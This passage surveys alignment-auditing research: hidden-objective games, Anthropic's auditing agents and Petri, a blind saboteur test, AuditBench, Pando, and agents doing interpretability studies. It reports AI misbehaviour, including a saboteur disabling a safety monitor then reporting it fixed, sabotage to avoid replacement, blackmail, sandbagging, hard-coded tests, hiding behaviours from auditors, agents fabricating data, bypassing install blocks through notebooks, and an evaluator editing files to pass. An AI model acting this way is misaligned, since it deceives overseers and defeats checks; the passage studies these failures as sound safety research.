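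The breakthrough was finding the few training documents that described reward-model errors. A team could then read the list of errors or ask the model for everything it knew about them. One researcher on the best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes by prompting the model with "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searching through the active sparse autoencoder features. One feature was most active on training texts about reward-model errors.

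The team could have won without any interpretability tool. Anthropic later tried the same sentence in semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, and found the crucial documents equally well, because the sentence and the documents both concern AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The win is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that a secret can be read directly from a model's activations.

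The recipes provide better evidence for interpretability. A semantic search for a chocolate omelette recipe only finds other recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe are about reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they cause the model to add chocolate. Anthropic still concluded that its work did not establish whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

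Four teams are too few to compare methods reliably, and a real model's faults may not trace back to a small set of documents. The game is also hard to repeat with people, because an auditor who has learned the answer cannot play again. Researchers can restart an agent from scratch as often as they like, so they can measure how often a method succeeds.

### The investigator agent

In July 2025, Anthropic presented three agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One of them, the investigator agent, carries out open-ended audits. It can chat with the target model, search its training data and inspect its autoencoder features. The agent chooses which tools to use, forms and tests hypotheses, and writes a report.

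In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often. The agent asked the target for travel advice for Switzerland, and the target suggested packing bottled water. This confirmed the habit, but the agent still had to find out why the target had it.

The investigator solved the game in 13% of runs under what the post calls realistic conditions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* gives a range of 10% to 13% and describes it as the rate at which the agent found the root cause. That may be a looser standard than the one for the human teams, who also had to identify all 52 errors.

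According to Boyer's reading-group notes (2025), each run took three to eight hours. The agent did far worse when its interpretability tools drew on data from all three training stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A real auditor would not know which stage to search, so the harder setting is more relevant.

Agents did much better with access to semantic search or interpretability tools, and Boyer interprets the results to mean that an agent needs at least one of the two to win. This fits the result with human teams, where only the team without training data failed. Talking to a model that has learned to hide its reasons seems to reveal its habits much more easily than what causes them.

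The 13% may also overestimate how well the agent would do on a new target of similar difficulty, because the researchers used this game both to develop the agent and to test it. They took measures against overfitting but warn that the result may still be unrepresentative.

### Early hypotheses and pooled reports

The investigator's main weakness was fixing on an early hypothesis. This is especially harmful in a game where 52 odd habits share one cause. An agent that confirms one habit, such as recommending bottled water, can spend the rest of its run collecting examples of it, and each example seems to support the first idea. Boyer adds that the agents did not always page through a tool's results and had trouble keeping track of their tasks over a long run. MAIA, the agent for image models, also tended to settle on a label too soon.

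Anthropic raised the solve rate to 42% by running many investigators in parallel and giving their findings to an outer agent. According to Boyer, the outer agent starts with ten randomly chosen reports. Pooling probably helps because separate runs fix on different ideas, and the outer agent has not spent hours pursuing any of them. It can also combine partial findings. Ten reports on unrelated odd habits give it much more reason to look for a deeper cause than a report on one habit would.

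If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten independent runs each had a 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 75% (1 − 0.87¹⁰). At 10% per run, the lower end of VentureBeat's range, it would be about 65%. The outer agent's 42% is far below both figures and close to the 43% chance of at least one success in four runs at 13% (1 − 0.87⁴).

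The 75% assumes that somebody knows which report is right. The outer agent does not, and on average 8.7 of its ten reports are wrong. The chance that exactly one report is right is

10 × 0.13 × 0.87⁹ ≈ 0.37

so in more than a third of cases the right answer appears once, alongside nine wrong ones. The chance that two or more are right is about 0.38. An outer agent that accepted a root cause only when two reports agreed on it would therefore succeed about 38% of the time, provided that the wrong reports did not also agree with one another. This is close to the real result, although the outer agent may have worked quite differently. If it never found the root cause without a correct report, it recognised the answer in about 56% of the cases where it had one (0.42/0.75). Picking a report at random would succeed only 13% of the time, the same as a single run.

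Recognising the right answer is probably easier in this game than in a real audit, because a correct report can cite documents that describe the errors. The calculation also applies to only one target. With an average of 13% over many targets, the agent might never succeed on some of them, and pooling would not help with those.

### The evaluation agent

The second agent builds a test for a behaviour from a written description. It also has access to the target model and, in some runs, an example prompt that brings the behaviour out. It plans an evaluation and carries it out using Claude Code. In one run, its to-do list included writing matched sets of questions, writing code to sample and grade the answers, analysing the results and trying out the finished evaluation. Anthropic tried the agent on ten models whose system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation) told them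 to behave in a particular way, such as deferring too much to the user.

Anthropic marked each evaluation by whether it distinguished the model with the behaviour from one without it, and 88% of runs passed. Boyer counts seven of the ten behaviours as successes and lists three failures:

- self-promotion
- hard-coding tests, where a model writes code to pass particular tests instead of solving the problem
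- research sandbagging, where a model deliberately does research tasks badly

VentureBeat reports that the agent ran five times on each model, for 50 runs in all. If the 88% refers to these runs, only six failed, so the agent must have succeeded in some of its runs on the three difficult behaviours.

Access to the target helped a little, but the example prompt made results worse, possibly because the agent built its evaluation too closely around the example. Boyer also criticises the evaluation plans for using too many metrics, too few samples and unrealistic prompts. An evaluation with all of these faults could still separate two very different models, so the 88% does not mean that the evaluations would accurately measure how often a behaviour occurs.

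The agent was good at reproducing published evaluations when it had the paper and the code. This is useful to a developer, but easier than discovering a behaviour nobody has described.

### The red-teaming agent

The third agent looks for undescribed behaviours by holding many conversations with the target in parallel. Each conversation starts from a seed instruction, a short idea for how to provoke the target. The agent can set the target's system prompt, write the opening of the target's answers, rewind a conversation to try another approach, and offer the target fictional tools. It can also reason privately.

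Boyer reports that the agent made two attempts at each of 255 seed instructions, or 510 conversations per investigation. A filter kept the 60 most concerning, and the researchers measured how many of these showed the planted behaviour. The agent uncovered seven of the ten behaviours. It narrowed the search, but a person still had to read the selected conversations, many of which were only potentially concerning, to reach a verdict.

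The targets' odd behaviours were written in their system prompts, and the agent sometimes used those prompts to uncover them. Some successes may therefore have been easier than if the behaviours had been trained into the model. The target could also influence the agent. In one conversation, the agent picked up a habit of the target's that was meant to grow stronger over time.

VentureBeat reports that this agent struggled with the same kinds of behaviour as the evaluation agent. Anthropic also ran the investigator 50 times on each of the ten models, without telling it what to look for, and it failed to identify hard-coding and research sandbagging. Running more copies of an agent will not fix a blind spot they all share. Boyer notes that the red-teaming agent's coding problems were not very hard, so its targets may have had little reason to cheat.

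### Use on released models

Anthropic developed the red-teaming agent for its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4. The agent's findings included what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, in which two copies of the model very often begin to express spiritual bliss if they talk to each other for long enough. The investigator also examined production models and found that they could produce harmful content, but it missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail and taking too much initiative.

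Anthropic and OpenAI soon ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic tested for sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, support for misuse and the ability to undermine safety evaluations.

In October 2025, Anthropic released *Petri*, an open-source auditing tool built around the same kind of agent. The agent tests a target model through long conversations with simulated users and tools, and Petri scores and summarises the target's behaviour. In tests of 14 frontier models with 111 seed instructions, it elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic later released Bloom, which is more like the evaluation agent. It generates scenarios for one chosen behaviour and measures how severe and frequent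 that behaviour is.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes another investigator agent, which starts from a known case of misbehaviour. It first reproduces the case reliably, then changes parts of the prompt to find the cause. In one scenario, a Gemini model summarising a budget spreadsheet sometimes sabotaged a recommendation to replace it. The agent found that removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. This causal test changes only the prompt and needs no access to the model's internals.

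### A blind test of the release audit

Anthropic has cited its release audits as evidence that current Claude models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether the audits could support that claim. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had internal knowledge of Anthropic. To produce the training examples, they instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the transcripts.

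In one audit conversation, a user asked a saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns, which disabled its detection of deception and self-preservation, and then reported that the monitor was fixed.

The researchers ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri on the three saboteurs and two benign models, using about 700 seed instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor, who did not know which models were which, had two hours to study the results. He identified all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

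The agent's own summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three models, the one whose training instructions had called for as much damage as possible. The instructions for the other two had called for subtle sabotage.

The agent had already found the evidence against those two. Scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall summary left it out and the averages hardly moved. If 20 out of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour instead of 2, the average rises by only 20 × 8/2,000, or 0.08. The human auditor succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. As with the outer agent in the hidden-objective game, the right answer was often present in a large amount of material, but the system failed to pick it out.

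The test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have caught all three saboteurs on its own if the comparison had been with the released Sonnet 4.5. The test was easier in other respects, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors, and the saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them. The result supports using the audit, with a person involved, to detect open sabotage, but it gives much less assurance about a model that recognises an audit and behaves well until it is over.

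### Later versions of the game

Anthropic has since reused the original game to test new tools. In *Natural language autoencoders*, it gave an auditor the same kind of Haiku target to test whether written descriptions of the target's activations help. In this version, the auditor wins by uncovering the single motivation behind the target's odd behaviours. Success depends on both the new tool and the auditor's underlying model.

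No one appears to have published solve rates on this game for agents that differ only in their backbone model. Such a comparison would now be hard to interpret, because the answer has been public since March 2025 and newer language models may have been trained on it. An agent could then guess the objective after seeing chocolate in one recipe, much as Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the indirect-object circuit from memory.

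Researchers outside Anthropic can also run the game. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* describes a copy of the target built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, along with its training data. Automated red-teaming fails to uncover the copy's objective, but it is the same as the original target's and is publicly known. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released a broader alternative, *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with different hidden behaviours.

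## What makes a hidden behaviour easy or hard to find

The hidden-objective game has a single target, so a low solve rate could mean the agent's tools are poor or this target is unusually hard. AuditBench, the set of 56 models from Sheshadri and colleagues, helps separate these explanations. It plants each of 14 behaviours in four ways, then tests the same agent's search for them with different tools.

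### How AuditBench hides a behaviour

Every target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, and another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

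Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. These documents only describe the behaviour, but a model trained on them behaves as described when it is told that it is PRISM-4.

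Many of the models confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models trained on demonstrations confessed on about 9% of test prompts and models trained on documents on about 51%. The researchers therefore collected confessions with an automated red-teaming program and had a language model rewrite them without the admissions. In the weaker form of secrecy training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the target model learns to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger form, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalises the original confessions, and it reduced the confession rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

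The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model tested in that role. It can always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and it usually has one extra tool. Each combination of tool and target gets 16 runs. In each run, the agent writes 25,000 tokens and then lists ten guesses, and the run succeeds if another language model judges that any of them matches the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous. The agent knows that there is something to find, and the benchmark includes no models without a planted behaviour, where a false positive would count against it.

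### Success by tool

Three of the black-box tools change how the agent samples from the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the start of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the target continues plain text with no chat format. Each of these tools also has a scaffolded version, in which a second copy of Haiku writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results. Another black-box tool supplies the 50 most concerning or bizarre transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing agent.

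The white-box tools are a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table gives a tool's average success over all 56 models if Sheshadri and colleagues report it.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | black-box | 58.0% |
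| Scaffolded user sampling | black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. The five tools averaged 46.9% on these targets, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. One of the five, honesty steering, scored about 11 points below chat, so the other four averaged about 51%. White-box tools made almost no difference on models that had the same secrecy training but learned from demonstrations. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone.

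The way the tools were set up weakens this as evidence against white-box access. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracles each returned a fixed report on 50 general prompts, and the agent could not run them on its own prompts. A behaviour that needs a trigger may barely show up in these reports. The agent could, however, give hints to the scaffolded tools, and the second model's work did not count towards the token limit.

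Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got better results with a newer white-box tool, described in *Introspection Adapters*. They used many models with known planted behaviours to train one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes any of the models describe what it has learned. The agent's success rate rose to 59% when this adapter was attached to the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues have since retrained some of the AuditBench models to correct a fault, and their best black-box tool now scores 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may have disappeared.

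Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that agents in the hidden-objective game found the root cause more often with natural language autoencoders than without them, and could succeed without the training data. The adapter from Shenoy and colleagues did less well on the open-source copy of that game's target. It revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two for the unmodified model, but it never revealed the objective behind them.

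### Success by training method

How a model acquired its behaviour affected the agent's success at least as much as the tool the agent used. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs against models that were trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, but on 22.2% against models that were trained on demonstrations and given the stronger kind. In this hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

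Scaffolded text completion shows the difference most clearly. On models trained on documents, it reached 86.6% with the weaker secrecy training and 82.6% with the stronger. Each of the four groups contains 14 models, so an overall average of 58.0% implies an average of only

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4%

on models trained on demonstrations. The likely reason is that a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 will write similar documents when asked to continue plain text, and those documents state the behaviour outright. Demonstrations contain no such statement. Secrecy training was also carried out in conversations, so it may do little to prevent disclosure outside them.

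Some of the drop under stronger secrecy training may have occurred because the researchers tuned the tools on 12 models that all had weaker secrecy training. Settings that suited those models may have worked less well on the others.

### Exposing evidence and using it

A tool can expose a behaviour without the agent recognising it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To examine it, they ran each tool on fixed inputs without the agent and asked a language model that knew the hidden behaviour whether each output would have pointed an auditor towards it. This tests only whether the output contains the evidence, because checking evidence against a known behaviour is easier than working out what the behaviour is.

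The scaffolded tools show how much the agent's use of a tool matters. Plain text completion gives the same access to the target as the scaffolded version, but it did not improve the agent's score, and the agent never called it in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When prefilling, the agent often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway. The scaffold handled the steps the agent neglected, but it also collected far more samples per call, which may explain some of the gain.

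Tools can also lead an agent away from a method that was working. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They identified the model that defers to users even when the users are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they identified the model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering made targets admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

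Sometimes agents saw the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One target, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that only handles the test cases and presents it as a full solution. The autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

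A stronger model might close much of this gap, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. Haiku is a small model, so these results are probably better evidence of what the tools expose than of what the best agents of 2026 could do with them.

### Pando and the elicitation confounder

One AuditBench model is sceptical of AI regulation. Against the version that was trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the autoencoder, and 15 with scaffolded prefilling, which uses no access to the model's internals. Without the prefilling runs, a study could have concluded that the autoencoder revealed something that conversation could not.

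In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder. A gain from an internal tool may only mean that the black-box baseline used poor prompts. To control for this, they built 720 models whose tendency to explain their own behaviour is known in advance.

Each model is a copy of Gemma 2 2B that answers yes or no to a description with ten fields. It decides by a hidden rule that uses one to four of those fields. In a scenario about breaking a safety policy, the rule might depend on whether oversight is low, whether logging is off and whether the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after their answer. Another third learned to give a false reason that cites only irrelevant fields, such as the user's trust score, and the rest learned no explanation.

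An auditor sees the model's answers to ten randomly chosen inputs and, in some conditions, one tool's output on the same ten. GPT-5.1 writes the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to the other 90 inputs. This is a fixed pipeline, although Zhong and colleagues call it an agent. That is an advantage here, because a tool can't score poorly just because an agent didn't use it.

The confounder can be stated exactly. Let A be the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the ten answers and the model's explanation, and A′ the best accuracy once the tool's output is added. Then

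0 ≤ A′ − A ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's decision on a new input, beyond what the answers and the explanation already give. If the explanation already states the true rule, I is zero and no tool can raise the best possible accuracy. If I is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points.

The table shows the prediction accuracy that Zhong and colleagues report for each kind of model on the 90 new inputs. The confidence intervals are about ±2 points.

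| Evidence besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

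Asking the model was the best method when it explained itself truthfully. When it gave no reason or a false one, only two internal methods helped, gradients and relevance patching, and the others did about as well as no tool. Gradients measure how strongly a small change in each field would move the model's answer between yes and no. Relevance patching, a related method, gives each field a relevance score.

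To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each method gave the fields in 80 of the models. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variance in relevance patching's scores but only 2% in the logit lens's, beyond what the field's name and value explained. The field's name alone explained 47% of the variance in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens therefore mostly shows which fields the model has read about, whether or not they affect its decision.

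Even the gains from gradients may not all be due to internal access. Zhong and colleagues also ran a simple program that finds decision trees consistent with the ten answers and has them vote. It used no language model or internal tool, and scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% on the three kinds of model, about the same as gradients. The program had been told that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor would not know. Still, its scores show that GPT-5.1 could have inferred more from the ten answers, so a tool might help by drawing attention to a pattern already visible in them. Relevance patching does seem to add something beyond this, because it was much better at identifying which fields mattered. Without explanations, its F1 for this was 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the program and 61.6% for GPT-5.1 with no tool.

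Setting up the same tools better probably would not improve the auditor's results much. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code spend about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 variants of the auditor. On the two scenarios Claude Code had not worked on, the best variant reached 80.6%, compared with 79.2% for relevance patching.

### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

Both benchmarks depend on fine-tuning a model to have one known behaviour. An objective that arises in ordinary training might be harder to find. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this kind of fine-tuning. It found that the average change in activations, even on unrelated text, reveals what the training was about. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites their conclusion that such models are unrealistically easy to detect and make poor auditing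 benchmarks. Ordinary training may spread a behaviour more widely through the network, and an auditor may not have an earlier version of the model without the behaviour to compare it with.

Shenoy and colleagues usually train their adapter before the behaviour is planted, so the behaviour is a change from the model used as the starting point for training. For two AuditBench behaviours, they instead started from a model that already had the behaviour. The rate at which the adapter made the model report the behaviour fell from 22% to 8% for one and from 26% to 10% for the other. Both rates were still well above the 0% found without an adapter, but the drop suggests that the method works much better on behaviours added after the adapter is trained than on those the model already had.

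Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than accidental ones. The AuditBench models were explicitly trained not to confess, which would not normally be true of a model with an accidental fault. Human auditors and ten detection methods failed to reliably identify the models that the UK's AI Security Institute trained to do badly on tests on purpose. The autoencoders in both benchmarks were trained on the original Llama and Gemma models, so they may have no feature for a behaviour added later. Training an autoencoder on the finished model would avoid this problem.

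Zhong and colleagues argue that a method's failure on a simple, artificial target is still informative, because the method is unlikely to work on a harder one. This is reasonable for gradients or the logit lens, which need no training of their own, but less so for autoencoders, for the reason just given. Sheshadri and colleagues respond to the problem by varying how the target models are trained, since nobody knows which training method best imitates a future model. In their tests, scaffolded text completion found more than 80% of the hidden behaviours learned from documents but under a third of those learned from demonstrations, so a developer who had tested only on the first kind would have overestimated it. An objective learned through reward is probably more like a behaviour learned from demonstrations, because no training document has to state it.

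### Behaviours nobody planted

Some AuditBench models had an unintended habit of writing the user's reply after finishing their own answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found this by having a language model scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviours other than the planted ones. A more specific check found it in 20.3% of the transcripts, nearly all from models with the stronger secrecy training. The cause was a bug in the training data, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst one fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%.

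The agents had encountered this fault in a fifth of their investigations, but their task was to name a planted behaviour, and nobody noticed the fault until a separate scan flagged it. The scan also raised other alarms that the researchers could not reproduce in about 17,000 further samples. Auditors of a real model would have to investigate all of those alarms too.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language, and Anthropic found a similar fault in its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five of these conversations with natural language autoencoders. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker well before it switched languages. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English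 but the answer had been left in the original language. The language switching was already obvious, and the white-box tool helped people find its cause.

White-box tools may matter more when a model's behaviour looks normal. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, descriptions of its activations showed it considering how to avoid detection. In the Opus 4.6 audit, such descriptions also indicated that the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check this against a known answer, but descriptions of this kind appeared more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the test inputs more realistic. Black-box tools had an advantage in AuditBench, whose models were trained to deny their behaviours but not to suspend them during an audit. They could lose that advantage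 if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) looks for sabotage in Gemini models that have had no hidden behaviour planted in them. It places the models in 17 simulated jobs that give them a reason to sabotage the work, and they misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. Many of these cases came from what the researchers call overeagerness, in which the model pursues its task or plays its role too zealously. The investigating agent found real misbehaviour, but there was no planted answer to show whether a hidden objective caused it.

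Other methods search for unplanned behaviours by comparing models. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a model's answers before and after a change such as fine-tuning and uses statistical tests to limit false alarms. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looks for internal features that one model has and another lacks, and treats each as a lead to test further.

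None of these audits can measure what share of a model's undesired behaviours it found. A missed behaviour becomes known only if something else later exposes it, as happened in 2025 with the blackmail that Anthropic's investigator agent overlooked.

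## Agents that carry out whole interpretability studies

The agents described so far started with a specific target, such as a feature, a circuit or a model with a planted behaviour. Several groups have also given agents only a question or a goal and left them to carry out the whole study. *Mechanist* (2026), for example, describes a system whose separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments using a library of 32 interpretability methods, verify the results and send faulty work back for revision. The success of such studies seems to depend heavily on whether the agent can measure its own progress.

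### Improving an autoencoder overnight

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes how a researcher in MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to design a better sparse autoencoder and left it running overnight. The test used an artificial model with about 16,000 known features, so a program could check whether the autoencoder's features were active when the true ones were present. The best existing design had an F1 of 0.88 on this test. Classifiers trained with the true answers reached 0.97, which the researcher took to be the practical ceiling.

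In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an autoencoder and reported the result. Training took about 20 minutes on one GPU. By morning the F1 score was 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher, it was 0.97. The average similarity between the autoencoder's directions and the true ones also rose, from 0.78 to 0.84.

The researcher supplied the benchmark, a file of instructions and ideas, and a repository of earlier code. The final design combined five changes. One was the researcher's own idea, and two were already options in the repository, one of which the researcher had hinted at. Claude took the other two from published papers without prompting. The more surprising of these came from a 2010 method called LISTA, which the researcher had never heard of. An ordinary autoencoder estimates the feature strengths in one pass, whereas Claude's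 version checks what the first estimate failed to reconstruct and corrects for it:

h′ = h + 0.3 E(x − x̂)

Here x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the first reconstruction, E is the encoder's weight matrix, and h holds the feature strengths before the encoder sets the weaker ones to zero. The encoder then keeps the strongest entries of h′. One correction worked best. With more than three, the reconstruction improved but the features matched the true ones less well. On a real language model, where nobody knows the true features, the better reconstruction might have looked like progress.

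The numerical target also made up for some poor judgement, because a reliable score stops an agent from adopting changes that don't help. But it can't recover a good idea that the agent wrongly rejected. In one round, a bug meant the experiment tested nothing, and Claude confidently concluded that the idea did not work. It found the mistake only after the researcher told it to check whether the code was running. Claude also tended to keep building on the first ideas that worked.

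The researcher suspects that the gains are partly specific to this one artificial model. On real language models, the LISTA change seems to break at the strength that worked best on the benchmark, and tests of the other changes have been inconclusive. Properly evaluating one change on real models can cost more than $1,000, which rules out the quick trial and error that made the overnight run productive. A reader who had given agents the same task reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which has not been tested on real models.

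### Experiments without a test suite

The interpretability company Goodfire has used agents for much less structured experiments. Its *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) contrasts this work with software development, where an agent can run tests and revise its code until they pass. An experiment has no such test, so if it finds nothing, the hypothesis may be wrong, the code may be faulty, or the agent may have given up too early.

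Goodfire's agents tended to be too optimistic. When an agent couldn't download a dataset, it might invent data showing the expected trend. Agents described an F1 of 0.5 as a meaningful signal, or emphasised the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. They also accepted implausibly good results, such as 100% accuracy caused by a bug. Goodfire had some success using a second language model as a critic. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in an experiment written by Claude Sonnet 4.

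The company's main practical advice is to let agents work in a notebook, a document that runs code in small steps and stores the results beside it. The target model stays loaded, so an agent that fixes an error can rerun one step instead of the whole program. A reviewer can also follow the work afterwards. But notebooks can weaken security. Some agents that were blocked from installing software ran the same command through the notebook.

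Goodfire also recommends giving several agents the same question, because they usually try different approaches and one useful result can justify the cost. If they all reach the same conclusion, Goodfire counts that as a replication, though a weak one if the agents use the same underlying model, since they may share its mistakes. People still have to check the results, and this has become the bottleneck. In one success that was easy to check, an agent asked to find interesting features in Evo 2, a model of DNA, found one for ribosomal RNA that researchers had already reported.

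### Checking studies by running their code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the checking of interpretability studies in *The Story is Not the Science*. Their system, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code and examines a study's code and data as well as its report. They tested it on 30 studies. Agents had produced 20 of these, ten replicating published work and ten answering open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were published studies by human researchers.

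MechEvalAgent answers up to 23 yes-or-no questions about each study. Some concern coherence, such as whether the code follows the plan and the conclusions follow from the results. To check reproducibility, it runs the code and has a fresh agent repeat the study without seeing the original report. It also tests whether the findings hold for a new model or new data. Each evaluation ran three times, and a failure in any run counted.

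Eighty percent of the studies failed at least one coherence check, and 93% failed at least one reproducibility check. These figures overstate the problems, because the agents fixed many of their coding errors a few steps later. On average, code checks failed 60% of the time, but replication checks failed only 13% of the time.

Some errors undermined the conclusions. In a replication of the indirect-object study, an agent reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But its circuit, tested alone, kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the correct name, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. Another agent calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples without saying so. It reported 0.66, while the full data gave 0.72, so it understated its own result. Tan, one of the researchers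 on the project, describes a supposed validation that ran no experiment and only checked whether a component was on the list of permitted ones. The human studies also had faults. For example, one repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments reported in its paper.

One human expert also reviewed each study with the same checklist. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, and 51 that they missed. In one case, an expert criticised an agent for switching to another model without a reason, but the code showed that the agent switched only after the first model failed to load. The experts caught other errors that MechEvalAgent missed, such as an effect that was reported for a whole task but came from only one part of it. The experts took 2.2 hours per study on average, while MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes for an agent's study and about an hour for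 a human's. MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks, but agreement fell to about 45% when it could not see or run the code.

The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and some of the 51 extra problems were matters of interpretation, such as whether copied code counts as redundant. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter prompts and file restrictions mostly stopped it, but Tan says nobody yet knows how to evaluate an evaluation agent.

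### Two research questions without a score

A study can pass all these checks and still fail to answer its question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied the harder test of whether an agent's study answers its question. The researchers took one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had an agent write its own paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

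Both questions involved a model's internals, though neither was typical interpretability work. The first was whether a language model's personas can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing its weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data, using properties specific to that kind of model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus GPU time.

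The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix only one bug in the scaffold. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, but they gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

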